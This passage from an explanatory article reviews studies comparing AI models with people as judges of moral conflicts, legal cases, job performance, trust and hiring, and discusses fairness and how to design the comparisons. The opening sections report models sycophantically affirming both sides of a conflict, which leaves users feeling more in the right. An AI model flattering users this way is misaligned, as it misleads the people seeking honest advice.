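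Newer models still clear both sides of a conflict, at rates that depend on how people access them. *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models* (Klem and Peters, 2026) ran the test on 1,000 conflicts with ChatGPT-5.3, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, through both the public chat websites and the programming interfaces that developers and most researchers use. DeepSeek cleared both narrators in 82.3% of conflicts through the programming interface, but in only 43.0% on its website. ChatGPT's rate was 24.2 percentage points higher on the website.

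Chat websites often add instructions that users don't see, which may explain the gaps, though the study couldn't isolate a cause. Because of these gaps, a score from the programming interface can be a poor guide to the advice Maria would get if she typed her story into the website. Reasoning may matter too. *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks* (Wang, 2026), a short course project, found that the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 was less prone to siding with both narrators.

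### Winning readers' approval

Dillion, Mondal and colleagues (2025) found in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise* that Americans rated GPT-4o's moral advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, a New York Times column.

"Correct" here means that readers judged the advice to be correct. They could check it only against their own opinions, so a columnist could lose points for saying something true but unwelcome. Clear, tactful writing could also raise the ratings without improving the advice.

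In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) asked people whether they agreed with a verdict and whether they thought a machine had written it. The researchers first collected answers to 60 scenarios, with reasons, from 30 people and two old OpenAI models of the GPT-3.5 family, davinci-002 and davinci-003. Another 153 people then judged the answers. They correctly identified whether an answer came from a human or the model 64% of the time when the model was davinci-002, and 71% when it was davinci-003.

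People agreed more with the human answers on questions with no moral stakes, but more with the models' answers on the most troubling dilemmas, although the latter difference was statistically clear only for davinci-003. One such dilemma asks whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a runaway trolley from killing five others.

Davinci-003 was less willing than the human writers to accept sacrifices of this kind. If most readers were unwilling too, that alone could explain its popularity. As in the test for replacing raters, people agree more often with a judge that always gives the popular verdict than with a typical person, whether or not that verdict is right.

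People also agreed less with answers they believed came from AI, regardless of who had written them. They may have marked answers down for seeming artificial, or they may have assumed that answers they disliked came from AI. An experiment by Cheng, Lee and colleagues gives some support to the second explanation. They told people at random that a reply came from a human or an AI, and the label didn't clearly change how much the reply influenced them. But influence isn't quite the same as agreement, so the experiment doesn't settle which explanation is right.

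Readers' approval is least reliable when they are part of the conflict. In another experiment from the preprint, 804 people imagined being the narrator of a conflict in which Reddit had blamed the narrator. Each then read a reply that either affirmed the narrator's behaviour or agreed with Reddit. Those who read the affirming reply felt about 62% more in the right and were 28% less willing to apologise or otherwise make amends. They also rated the reply's quality 9% higher, so a study that scored models by approval would have ranked the two replies in the opposite order from one that scored them by agreement with Reddit.

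Another 800 people each discussed a real conflict of their own with a model. Those who talked to an affirming model felt about 25% more in the right and 10% less willing to make amends afterwards. Nobody knew who was at fault in these conflicts, so some participants may have been right to feel that way. But the affirming model had this average effect without information establishing who was at fault.

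People's approval can also shape the models, because companies train them partly on people's choices between pairs of replies. Cheng, Yu and colleagues examined such choices for 1,445 requests for advice. The preferred replies offered emotional validation in 38% of cases and the rejected replies in 33%. The difference is small, but training repeats it over many examples.

Approval would be better evidence if it came from people who had heard both sides and had to defend their choice. Even then, it would only show that the advice had survived those people's criticism, and they could all miss the same thing.

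### Following the rule

The law offers a standard that doesn't depend on popularity, because legislators and earlier courts set the rules before anyone knows who the defendant will be. Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, tested how closely US federal judges follow it. They gave 31 judges an appeal in an invented war-crimes case and varied the precedent (an earlier decision that courts are supposed to take into account) and how sympathetic the defendant seemed, which was legally irrelevant.

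The federal judges' rate of upholding the lower court's decision differed by 45 percent between the two defendants, while the precedent had no detectable effect. Law professors had predicted that the precedent would matter more. With only 31 participants, the true difference between the defendants could be much smaller or larger.

In *Judge AI* (2025), Posner and Saran gave the same case to GPT-4o. They could compare its decisions with those of the federal judges and with those of 91 law students, whose results appear in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision Making* (2024).

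| Who decided | Did the precedent matter? | Did sympathy matter? |
|---|---|---|
| 31 federal judges | No detectable effect | Yes, strongly |
| 91 law students | Yes, strongly | No |
| GPT-4o | Yes, strongly | No |

Posner and Saran tried several ways of wording the instructions to make GPT-4o decide more like the federal judges, with little success.

There is a good case that GPT-4o was the better judge. The law should treat two defendants alike if they did the same thing, and the researchers designed the sympathetic details to be irrelevant. The federal judges also didn't defend their leniency. Their written reasons discussed precedent and policy but left out the defendant's character, so a lawyer reading them could not have challenged what seems to have swayed the decision.

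The case for the federal judges is that rules can't anticipate every situation, and that experience teaches people when to bend them. The precedent was also a weak one, so they may have been entitled to give it little weight. Posner has pointed out that the law students decided as GPT-4o did. "Would you want law students to be judges?" he asked in an April 2026 lecture, quoted in the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*

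The comparison with students suggests that experienced lawyers decide differently from beginners, but not that they decide better, since they could have picked up bad habits as well as wisdom. If the federal judges thought the defendant's character justified mercy, they could have written that down, but they didn't. Based on this one case, GPT-4o seems better at applying the law as written. Whether that made it a better judge depends, as Posner and Saran put it, on questions of legal philosophy "that have stumped scholars for centuries".

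We also shouldn't conclude that federal judges generally decide by sympathy. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 of them a car-accident case and found no evidence that sympathy made a difference, and at best weak evidence that the law did. Spamann (2021), in *Judges in the Lab*, reports no effect of precedent among 299 judges from seven countries. The finding that legal rules have a weak influence has therefore held up better than the finding that sympathy has a strong one.

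Posner and his collaborators then compared human judges with AI models on a problem in which courts must decide which jurisdiction's law applies. The judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, whereas the models applied the rules consistently and made no mistakes. This result favours the models more clearly than the earlier one, because a legal error is a mistake regardless of one's views on mercy.

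Posner's lecture also raised the objection that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its decision. That is a real problem, but the war-crimes experiment suggests that it applies to human judges too.

Following a rule doesn't help a judge who has the facts wrong. UNC School of Law's *AI Jury Finds Teen Not Guilty in Mock Trial* (2025) describes an October 2025 mock trial, based on a real case, in which ChatGPT, Claude and Grok acted as the jury. They unanimously acquitted a teenager of robbery, although the judge in the real case had found the defendant guilty. Whether someone committed a robbery is a question of fact, so at least one of the verdicts was wrong, but we can't tell which from the disagreement alone. The models' unanimity adds little evidence, because they discussed the case with one another before voting.

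### Ignoring what shouldn't matter

Even without an agreed right answer, we can check whether a judge gives the same answer when nothing important has changed. Some models have failed this test badly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) used dilemmas in which a self-driving car's brakes have failed and the judge chooses who will die. An earlier study had used the same dilemmas to work out which lives models preferred to save.

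Oh and Demberg gave 50,000 of the dilemmas to LLaMA2-7B, a small model from 2023, and changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". This reversed almost all of the model's apparent preferences about whom to save, because it now nearly always chose (B) or gave no usable answer. When they instead swapped the original labels, so that "Case 2" came first, the model strongly favoured whichever option was labelled "Case 1". The earlier findings about this model's moral preferences therefore mostly reflected how the options were labelled.

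Small changes in wording shifted the preferences of every model tested. The models did much better on scenarios with no real dilemma, where they stayed accurate across wordings.

Models can also give different answers to the same question. Klem and Peters gave the chat websites each pair of stories three times. In 91.4% of cases, the model either cleared both narrators every time or never did. The result varied in the other 8.6%. Researchers who test the effect of changing a name or a label need to subtract this background variation before attributing a different answer to the change.

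These studies didn't collect the same figures for people, so we can't conclude from them that people are more consistent. Oh and Demberg cite evidence that people cope well with typos and similar changes that do affect models. But the war-crimes case suggests that other irrelevant details affect people a great deal. *Comparing AI and human moral reasoning* (Barabadi, Fotuhabadi and colleagues, 2026) also summarises research which found that people are more willing to sacrifice one person to save several when they read a dilemma in a foreign language.

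A model that agrees with a crowd can also copy its inconsistencies. When Reddit had blamed the poster, the eight models in *Social Sycophancy* were more likely to do the same if the post mentioned a wife or girlfriend than if it mentioned a husband or boyfriend. The forum's verdicts already leaned this way, and the models exaggerated the pattern. Posts about wives may differ from posts about husbands in other ways, so a better test would change "wife" to "husband" in the same post and see whether the verdict changes.

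It isn't always obvious which details are irrelevant. Most people are more willing to divert a trolley towards one person than to push that person in front of it, though one person dies either way. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri found the same pattern in both of their models, and it was especially strong in davinci-003. People and models are both being inconsistent if only the number of deaths matters, but they are responding to an important difference if it matters whether you use someone's body to stop the trolley. A consistency test can't show which view is right, because whoever designs the test has to choose one of them first.

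### Can the majority be wrong?

Philosophers disagree about whether there are moral facts, truths about right and wrong that hold regardless of what anyone thinks. If there are, a majority can be mistaken about them, as majorities presumably were in societies that approved of slavery. A model could then be right about Maria even if all her colleagues are wrong.

Neither a recording nor a score against the crowd's verdicts could show that a model is better than the crowd at deciding who is to blame, so the model's defenders would have to argue for its verdicts. They might point to something the crowd had overlooked, or show that the crowd's verdict on Maria is inconsistent with its verdicts on similar people. The argument would have to persuade us on its merits, and it would be just as good if a person had thought of it.

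On the other view, blame depends only on a community's standards, and there is no further fact about blame for the community to get wrong. A model could predict or apply those standards, but it couldn't discover that they were mistaken. The research on social norms suggests that it might predict them better than most members of the community do.

A model could still correct people who misapply their own standards. Suppose everyone in Maria's office accepts that people may leave a meeting once it runs over. Tom did so last week and nobody minded, but now Maria's colleagues all blame her for doing the same. A model that blamed neither of them would apply the office's standard more accurately than her colleagues did.

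On this view, it also matters a great deal whose standards the model applies. Maria's colleagues may judge her differently from Reddit's users, so a model that learned to match the forum perfectly might tell her that she did nothing wrong when, by her office's standards, she did.

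## Do models judge people at work more accurately or more fairly?

Maria's company can check some of what her manager writes in her annual review, whereas nobody can look up whether she was rude. If he says she handles too few customer complaints, the company can count them. If he predicts that she would make a good team leader, it can promote her and see how she does. Researchers therefore have a better chance of finding out whether a model is right about people at work. But a judge can be right more often and still treat some people unfairly.

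### Rating performance

Managers who rate their staff from 1 to 5 tend to avoid low marks (leniency) and put most people in the middle (centrality). In one firm, 81% of employees got a 3 and only 4% got a lower mark. In *When Algorithms Rate Performance*, Rilke and Sliwka (2026) tested GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, for the same tendencies.

The researchers first asked the model to rate how the chief executives of the S&P 500, an index of large US companies, had performed in 2024. Rating them one at a time, it gave 61% a 3, 37% a 4 and nobody a 1. Those ratings could be right, since people who run such companies may all be fairly good at it. The researchers then told the model to give a 1 to the worst fifth, a 2 to the next fifth and so on. The table shows how often it gave the lowest mark in this and two other tests, where about 20% should have received it.

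| What GPT-5-mini rated | Given the lowest mark, one at a time | Given the lowest mark, five at a time |
|---|---|---|
| Chief executives | 0.2% | 0.8% |
| Applications for junior jobs | 10% | 19% |
| Workers on a typing task | 22% | Not tested |

Rilke and Sliwka suggest that the model learned its reluctance from the polite way people write about one another, and that seeing several people together gives it another basis for its ratings. But a wider spread of ratings isn't always more accurate. The chief executives' average rating rose when the model compared them with each other, and nobody knows what the correct average was.

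The job applications come closer to having a right answer. GPT-5-mini wrote 540 of them at five set levels of quality, and a separate session of the model rated them without knowing the levels. Again, no people rated them. With ordinary labels such as "meets expectations", the model's ratings missed the intended level by an average of 0.75 points when it saw one application at a time and 0.51 when it saw five. It gave the lowest mark to 1% of the worst applications when it saw them one at a time and to about 40% when it saw five together. Since the same model wrote and rated the applications, this shows that it can recover its own idea of a bad application, which an employer might not share.

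The typing task does have a human baseline and a ground truth. In an earlier experiment by Kusterer and Sliwka, workers copied words from 100 hard-to-read images, ten to a page. A supervisor saw a worker's score on one random page and the average and spread of all workers' scores, then had to estimate that worker's score on all ten pages. GPT-5-mini got the same information.

One page is weak evidence about a worker, because it may have been unusually easy or hard. A good estimate therefore lies between the worker's score on that page and the average worker's score of 42.5%. GPT-5-mini made this adjustment almost perfectly. Its ratings followed the formula 20.2 + 0.525 × the page score, so a worker who got 30% on the page was rated 36, and one who got 90% was rated 67.

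If the page was 10 points away from the worker's true score, the human supervisors' ratings were typically off by 17 points and the model's by 8. When the supervisors knew that the worker's bonus depended on the rating, they rated the worker about 10 points higher, and their typical error rose to 21 points, while the model's stayed at 8.

This is strong evidence that the model was more accurate than a single supervisor at this task, but the task was mostly arithmetic. A spreadsheet could apply the formula, much as anyone could add up Burgess's 21 facts about a parolee. When no bonus was at stake, the supervisors were also about right as a group, and their average rating after a page score of 40% was 41, the same as the model's. They disagreed a lot with each other, but averaging the ratings of several supervisors would remove much of that variation. When a bonus was at stake, 10 extra points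 were worth 20 cents to the worker, and some supervisors may have known that they were being generous.

### Spotting future leaders

Judging someone's potential is harder, because the evidence is vaguer and the outcome may be years away. Companies often have trained assessors score candidates for senior jobs on how they handle simulated business problems. *Use of artificial intelligence in leadership competency development and selection* (Bronkhorst and Becker, 2026) tested whether software could do the scoring.

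*Can an algorithm judge a future leader?* (Dolan, 2026) describes how the researchers collected 33 million words that 15,411 applicants had written in such exercises between 2012 and 2021. They used topic modelling to find words and ideas that tended to occur together, and psychologists interpreted the resulting 38 clusters as skills, such as "strategic thinking". Experts then labelled examples of each skill to train the software, which wasn't a chatbot, to recognise that skill in new answers.

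The software and three assessors, each with more than 30 years' experience, scored another 1,168 applicants. The software's overall scores correlated with the assessors' at 0.63, and the correlation reached 0.73 elsewhere in the study. The software also used more of the scale than the assessors did.

The researchers compared the scores with career progress in a group that included 80 leaders at a manufacturing company. The correlations with outcomes ranged from 0.51 to 0.54, which is respectable for a prediction about careers. But with a sample of 80, a correlation of 0.5 could plausibly be anything from about 0.3 to 0.65. If experienced assessors achieved a correlation of 0.45 on the same people, we couldn't tell whether their judgements or the scores were more accurate. Bronkhorst also works for a firm that sells assessments, so a test by someone else would be valuable.

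The result fits earlier research. *Automatic scoring of speeded interpersonal assessment center exercises via machine learning* (2023) found that scores were about as closely related to outcomes when software replaced one or more assessors. The software agreed with assessors more when the assessors agreed with one another.

General language models can do similar scoring with less special training. In *Scalable AI-based clinical communication training and automated assessment* (2026), GPT-5.4 rated how well clinicians communicated, including how much empathy they showed. Its scores correlated at 0.76 with the average human rating, which put it in the upper range of the human raters when the researchers held out each rater in turn. The comparison was fair, but it measured agreement with raters' opinions and didn't test whether the patients of highly rated clinicians did better.

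### Whom do models trust?

A model can also judge how far to trust someone, for example when a bank asks it how much to lend. Lerman and Dover (2025), in *A Closer Look at How Large Language Models "Trust" Humans*, gave five models and about 1,000 people descriptions of a manager, a babysitter, a trip guide, someone starting a charity and someone starting a business. The models and people rated the manager or decided how much money or time to entrust to the others. The descriptions varied in competence, kindness, honesty, gender, age and religion. Each model judged 144 descriptions per situation, 12 times each, for a total of 43,200 simulated decisions across the five models.

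People and models generally trusted someone more if the description suggested competence or honesty, but people tended to form one overall impression. In the loan scenario, people's ratings of the borrower's kindness and honesty correlated at 0.87, compared with 0.48 to 0.72 for the models. The models' ratings were more accurate in this respect, because the researchers had combined the traits independently, so a kind borrower was no more likely to be honest than an unkind one.

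The models were also more predictable than people. In the babysitter scenario, the sitter's traits and background accounted for 56% to 84% of the variation in how long models would leave a child with them, compared with 21% for people. Part of this difference comes from the study design. Each model answered the same questions many times, whereas each person answered once, so differences of opinion between people would lower the human figure even if each person were very consistent.

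The effects of details that should matter little are more worrying. The table shows how much these details changed the suggested loan. Figures marked "unclear" could easily be due to chance.

| Judge | Man instead of woman | Aged 60 instead of 20 | Jewish instead of Christian |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | +$5,400 | +$23,200 | +$3,000 (unclear) |
| GPT-4o mini | +$2,700 | +$16,600 | +$1,700 |
| o3-mini | +$7,300 | +$34,700 | +$13,900 |
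| Gemini 2 Flash | +$1,900 | +$10,800 | +$2,600 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | +$7,700 | +$14,500 | +$13,100 |
| 201 people | −$4,300 (unclear) | −$4,200 (unclear) | +$4,500 (unclear) |

Lerman and Dover conclude that the models showed stronger and more systematic demographic effects than people. The data seem to support this for age. For gender and religion, the estimated effects in people are about as large as those in many of the models, but they are uncertain, mainly because the study had only 201 answers from people and about 1,700 from each model. The data show that the models treated men and women differently, but can't rule out that people did too.

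The effects also depended on the situation. Ratings of the manager hardly changed with gender, age or religion. Hebrew University's *The Hidden Logic Behind AI's Judgments of People* (2026) also reports that some models rewarded a trait that others penalised, so a bank's choice of model could determine who gets a loan.

Nobody in the study borrowed anything, so there is no way to tell whose loans were wiser. A 60-year-old with decades of experience may be a better risk than a 20-year-old, but it's hard to think of a good reason to lend someone more for being a man.

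### The applicants nobody hired

A bank learns who repays only among the people it lends to, and an employer learns how well applicants perform only if it hires them. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, and it makes it hard to show that a model would have chosen better than a person.

Suppose a manager hires 50 of 100 applicants, and 40 of those hired do well. A model given the same applications would also have hired 50 people, only 30 of whom the manager also hired.

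| | Known to do well | Outcome unknown | Possible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager's 50 choices | 40 | 0 | 80% |
| Model's 50 choices | 27 of the 30 that the manager also hired | 20 | 54% to 94% |

The manager met the other 20 and turned them down, so they might not have done as well as the 30. If they had done as well, the model's success rate would be 90%. But if they were rude at the interview, or had obviously lied about their experience, most of them might have failed. The model could be much better than the manager or much worse, and we can't tell which by collecting more data about the people the manager hired.

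The classic attempt to solve this problem concerns judges who decide whether defendants await trial in jail or at home. *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) used the fact that courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, so strict and lenient judges see similar defendants.

Say that a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, of whom 18 commit a crime, and a strict judge releases 80 of another 100, of whom 15 do. Researchers can have an algorithm pick ten more defendants to jail from the lenient judge's 90. If seven of those ten are among the 18 who committed crimes, the algorithm ends up releasing 80 people who commit 11 crimes, compared with the strict judge's 15. Every outcome in this comparison is known, because the lenient judge really did release all 90. (The trick only works in one direction, since nobody knows what the ten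 people whom the lenient judge jailed would have done.)

In one simulation, Kleinberg and colleagues' algorithm could cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut jailing by up to 41.9% without more crime. Judges may care about more than the overall crime rate, so the researchers also checked violent crime and racial disparities, and found that both could fall together. This is some of the best evidence that software can beat professionals at a judgement with serious consequences. However, the algorithm had learned from the outcomes of past cases, so the result is only weak evidence of how well a chatbot would judge someone from reading a file.

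### Untrained people against a risk tool

Whether a model beats people can also depend on how researchers present the task. In 2018, Dressel and Farid asked 400 people online to predict whether defendants would commit another crime within two years. Each person read 50 short descriptions that gave the defendant's age, sex, current charge and earlier offences. They were right 62% of the time, while COMPAS, a commercial tool that courts use to score risk, was right 65% of the time. Pacific Standard's *Does Big Data Belong in Courtrooms?* reports that a formula with only two inputs, age and number of convictions, did as well as COMPAS, which used 137.

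Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, repeated the experiment and got nearly the same result. But they noticed that the original design had given participants advantages that real judges rarely have. The descriptions contained little except the most useful facts, about half of the defendants were rearrested, and participants learned after every answer whether they had been right.

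When the researchers asked about violent crime, for which only 11% were rearrested, people who got no feedback were right 60% of the time and COMPAS was right 89% of the time. Someone who predicted that nobody would be rearrested would also have been right 89% of the time.

Ranking the defendants by risk is a better test. Lin and colleagues had ten further facts, such as employment and drinking, about one group of defendants. The half of this group that human participants thought riskiest contained 58% of those who later went back to prison, compared with 50% for a random half. The half picked by an established risk tool contained 74%, and the half picked by a new statistical model contained 80%. The extra facts helped the statistical model rank defendants but hardly helped the participants, which fits the older finding that professionals do relatively worse when they have interview material.

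### More accurate overall, worse for some

When an employer chooses a judge, it matters who the mistakes are about as well as how many there are. Suppose a manager and a model each judge 1,000 written applications, 100 of them by people who learned English late in life.

| Judge | Right about 900 native speakers | Right about 100 late learners | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 80% | 80% | 80% |
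| Model | 90% | 60% | 87% |

The model makes 70 fewer mistakes in total but twice as many about the late learners, so researchers who reported only the last column would recommend the model.

The kind of mistake matters too. In Dressel and Farid's experiment, both COMPAS and the human participants wrongly predicted reoffending for close to 40% of the Black defendants who did not reoffend, but for less than 30% of the white defendants who did not. Replacing the people with COMPAS would not have narrowed that gap. *Algorithmic fairness* summarises an earlier investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that COMPAS made the opposite mistake more often for white defendants, rating them low-risk when they went on to reoffend.

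The company behind COMPAS replied that a given score meant the same for everyone. According to Route Fifty's *A Popular Algorithm Is No Better at Predicting Crimes Than Random People* (2018), Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend, and satisfying both standards is mathematically impossible. An invented example with 100 people in each group shows why.

| | Group A | Group B |
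|---|---|---|
| Labelled high-risk | 60, of whom 36 reoffend | 20, of whom 12 reoffend |
| Labelled low-risk | 40, of whom 8 reoffend | 80, of whom 16 reoffend |
| Non-reoffenders labelled high-risk | 24 of 56 (43%) | 8 of 72 (11%) |
| Reoffenders labelled low-risk | 8 of 44 (18%) | 16 of 28 (57%) |

The labels mean the same in both groups, since 60% of the people labelled high-risk and 20% of those labelled low-risk reoffend. Yet among people who do not reoffend, those in group A are about four times as likely as those in group B to be labelled high-risk. This happens because 44% of group A reoffend, compared with 28% of group B. When the rates differ, no imperfect judge, human or machine, can give the labels the same meaning in both groups and also make this error equally often in each. Somebody has to decide which standard matters more, and that can't be worked out from the accuracy figures.

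Averages over many jobs can also hide unfairness. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied 4 million applications to 156 employers that all used software from one company, pymetrics. The software scores how applicants play online games and isn't a language model. US guidelines treat a ratio below 0.8 between two groups' recommendation rates as a warning sign. Overall, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90, but in about one in ten positions the ratio for Black applicants was clearly below 0.8.

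### The same mistake everywhere

A manager who underrates Maria keeps her out of one job, but a model that underrates her may keep her out of every job if all employers use it. Suppose each of ten employers wrongly rejects 20% of good applicants. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that a good applicant gets ten rejections is 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If they all use one model that gives the same answer every time, the chance is 20%. Each employer is equally accurate in both cases, so testing a single employer would not reveal the difference.

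The pymetrics data show a milder version of this. Among people who applied for ten positions, the software recommended rejecting 4% from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, that share would have been below 0.1%. In an earlier experiment, researchers sent 83,000 applications to 108 big companies, and rejections looked independent from one company to the next.

Even when firms use different language models, some applicants can still be rejected everywhere, because the models make similar choices. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) simulated firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants for the same job. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none.

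Some of those applicants were presumably weak. *Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) therefore changed only the names and graduation dates on invented career profiles, to suggest a different race, gender or age. Ten models, including Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, chose which of two applicants to call for an interview. The researchers tested each model before and after the training that turns it into an assistant.

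That training made the models better at picking the applicant whose skills and background fitted the job. It also made them agree with each other more, and the share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6% to 17.3%. Among the trained models, the share ranged from 12.2% for one demographic group to 21.7% for another. Qualifications can't explain that gap, because every group had the same profiles. Age explained most of it: the training made models 3.6% less likely to call back applicants over 45. In the loan experiment, models had favoured older people, so testing a model on one kind of decision may not show which groups it favours in another.

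*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (2026) points out that these simulations ignore the fact that a firm whose favourite candidate takes another job will hire someone further down its list. If there are 80 jobs for 100 people, 20 will be left without one whether or not the firms share a model, but a shared model changes who those 20 are. If the model underrates people over 45, they will make up more of the 20 than they would if each firm had its own prejudices.

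## Which people, and how many, does a fair comparison need?

Before Maria's company replaces her manager's ratings with a model's, it should find out whether the model judges people better. It could compare the model with managers like hers, strangers who do online tasks for pay, trained assessors, or colleagues who have known her for years. The choice matters because the model might be more accurate than only some of these groups.

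### Experts, crowds and friends

*When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2025) compares ratings of 200 text conversations in which one person described a personal problem and another tried to help. Two communications professors and a junior colleague, crowd workers, and three models rated how empathic the helpers' replies were. The 21 questions included how far the helper validated the other person's emotions or gave unsolicited advice.

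The table shows agreement on a typical question, measured with a version of kappa that counts large disagreements more heavily. The model is Gemini 2.5 Pro. GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave similar ratings.

| Comparison | Agreement |
|---|---|
| One expert with another expert | 0.58 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the experts' median rating | 0.60 |
| Crowd workers with the experts' median rating | 0.33 |

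Gemini was much closer to the experts than the crowd was, and looks about as good as an expert. The comparison with experts slightly favours Gemini, because its ratings were compared with the experts' median, which is steadier than one expert's rating. If we treat kappa like a correlation, a fourth expert as good as these three would reach about 0.68 against their combined rating. Gemini was also given examples that experts had scored. The experts were three of the paper's authors, so matching their ratings partly means matching the researchers' view of empathy.

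The crowd workers were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions. When one helper replied, "Yea, we all wish things were different", the experts thought the reply dismissed the other person's feelings. One crowd worker agreed, but another thought it validated those feelings.

In one set of conversations, the people who had described their problems also rated how understood or cared for they felt. On six questions, the crowd agreed with them more (0.33) than the experts did (0.11), which suggests the crowd wasn't simply worse. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the crowd and the people who had described their problems both inflated their ratings to be nice, which could make the two groups look more alike than they were. Still, a model that rates replies as experts do might be good at marking a trainee counsellor's work but poor at predicting whether Maria felt better afterwards.

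The right comparison group depends on the claim. For claims about people in general, *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026) proposes a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. A company that wants to replace trained assessors with a model needs to compare the model with them.

People who know Maria are harder to compare fairly with the model, because they have information that it lacks. In the 2015 Facebook study, the program needed 10 Likes to beat a colleague but 300 to beat a spouse. Comparing the model with Maria's husband would be a good way to find out whose opinion of her to trust, provided that he has no reason to flatter her, but it would be a poor test of skill at reading a file.

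Whether a model does better than people can depend on whether it is compared with individuals or with their combined answer. In the videos of friends and strangers, Gemini 3.5 Flash did better than the average rater but worse than the raters' majority vote.

### What both sides need to have in common

Even the right people can get a misleading score if they work under different conditions from the model. Any of the following mismatches could make the model look better than it is.

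| Condition | Example of a mismatch |
|---|---|
| Material | People hear a recording once, while the model has a transcript |
| Question | People give their own view, while the model predicts the average view, as in the norms study |
| Time | People have ten seconds, while the model can reason for minutes |
| Incentives | People earn the same whether or not they try |
| Practice | The model gets examples with the answers, while people start cold |
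| Answers averaged | The model's score uses the average of five answers, while each person answers once |

In *What's the Meaning of Superhuman Performance in Today's NLU?*, Declerck, Tedeschi and colleagues (2023) found several problems with how SuperGLUE, a set of ten language tests, compares programs with people. The best programs of the time, trained specifically for these tests, beat the human baseline on six. But on seven of the ten, people had answered only 3% to 40% of the questions that the programs answered.

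On one test of yes-or-no questions, people scored 89.0% and the best program scored 92.4%. The human score came from a random sample of 100 of the 3,245 questions, so it could easily be off by six points in either direction, which is more than the 3.4-point gap.

Pay also differed between tests, with workers earning $3.60 an hour on a reading test where the programs won and $23.75 on several others. Some reference answers were wrong too. One passage called shower gel a perfectly acceptable substitute for shampoo, but the reference answer was that washing your hair with it was bad. A program can learn the quirks of an answer key from its training examples, but a person who reads the passage carefully is marked wrong. Declerck and colleagues concluded that there was no real evidence either that the programs were superhuman or that people were still better.

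Readers often can't check for these problems. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked at 101 reports introducing tests in which models answer questions about images. Of these, 52 had no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of people it was based on. Only one mentioned a time limit for the people, and only one gave their screen resolution.

Kang and colleagues then measured how much such details matter. They recruited 153 people, most of whom answered questions from ten of these tests, and ran 20 models on the same questions. When people saw each image for 80 milliseconds before reading the question, they were right 66.9% of the time, and 13 models beat them. When people read the question first and looked for as long as they liked, they were right 81.0% of the time, and only six models beat them. Most of these questions did not involve social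 judgement, but someone who knows in advance to watch Maria's face will presumably also notice more than someone who learns afterwards that the question is about her.

The researchers recommend letting people read the question first and take their time, because that best matches what models do. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of AI's chemical and biological abilities, calls for developers to report how many people took part, how they were recruited, what qualifications they had and what resources they could use. Studies of social judgement could adopt the same rules.

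Testing people and models under identical conditions isn't always fair. Firestone's *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* distinguishes what a system knows (its competence) from what it shows in a test (its performance). For example, babies stare longer at an object that seems to float than at one resting on a surface, so they expect things to fall. Yet they happily drop their favourite toys, which might wrongly suggest that they know nothing about gravity.

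An image program labelled a meaningless pattern "crossword puzzle", but it had to pick from a fixed list of labels. People given the same kind of list for such patterns tended to agree with the program more often than chance would predict. GPT-4's low score on the faux pas test also seems to reflect a problem of performance rather than ability, since it could identify the likelier answer but didn't commit to it.

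Firestone suggests three remedies: give the machine human limits, give people the machine's limits, or adapt the task to each. Psychologists already adapt tasks in this way when they reward mice with water and adults with money. The opposite mistake is to score machines against an inflated idea of what people can do, which *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* calls "anthropofabulation". Researchers can correct this by testing people to see how well they actually do.

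### How many judgements are enough?

Suppose that people are right about 54% of statements when they try to spot lies, and that a model is really right about 60%. A small test could easily miss this difference or even reverse it. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (called 80% power), while accepting a 5% risk of finding one that isn't there. Each side then needs roughly this many judgements:

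*n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × p(1 − p) / d²*

Here *d* is the gap between the two accuracies and *p* is their average. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 are the points on a bell curve that correspond to the 5% risk and the 80% chance. With a gap of 0.06 and an average of 0.57, each side needs about 1,070 judgements.

| Model's true accuracy, if people's is 54% | Judgements needed per side |
|---|---|
| 57% | 4,300 |
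| 60% | 1,070 |
| 64% | 380 |
| 74% | 90 |

The formula assumes that the judgements are independent, and they often aren't. If 107 people judge the same ten statements, that makes 1,070 judgements. But one brilliant liar might fool nearly all of them, and we would have learned about one liar, not 107. If *m* people judge each statement, and *ρ* is the correlation between two people's results on the same statement, then *N* judgements are worth only:

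*N / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)*

With a correlation of 0.2, the 1,070 judgements carry as much information as 1,070 / (1 + 106 × 0.2), or about 48, independent ones. Information is also lost when a few people judge many statements, because each person brings the same skill and habits to all of them. If ten people judge 107 statements each, and the correlation between one person's results is 0.02, their 1,070 judgements carry as much information as about 340 independent ones.

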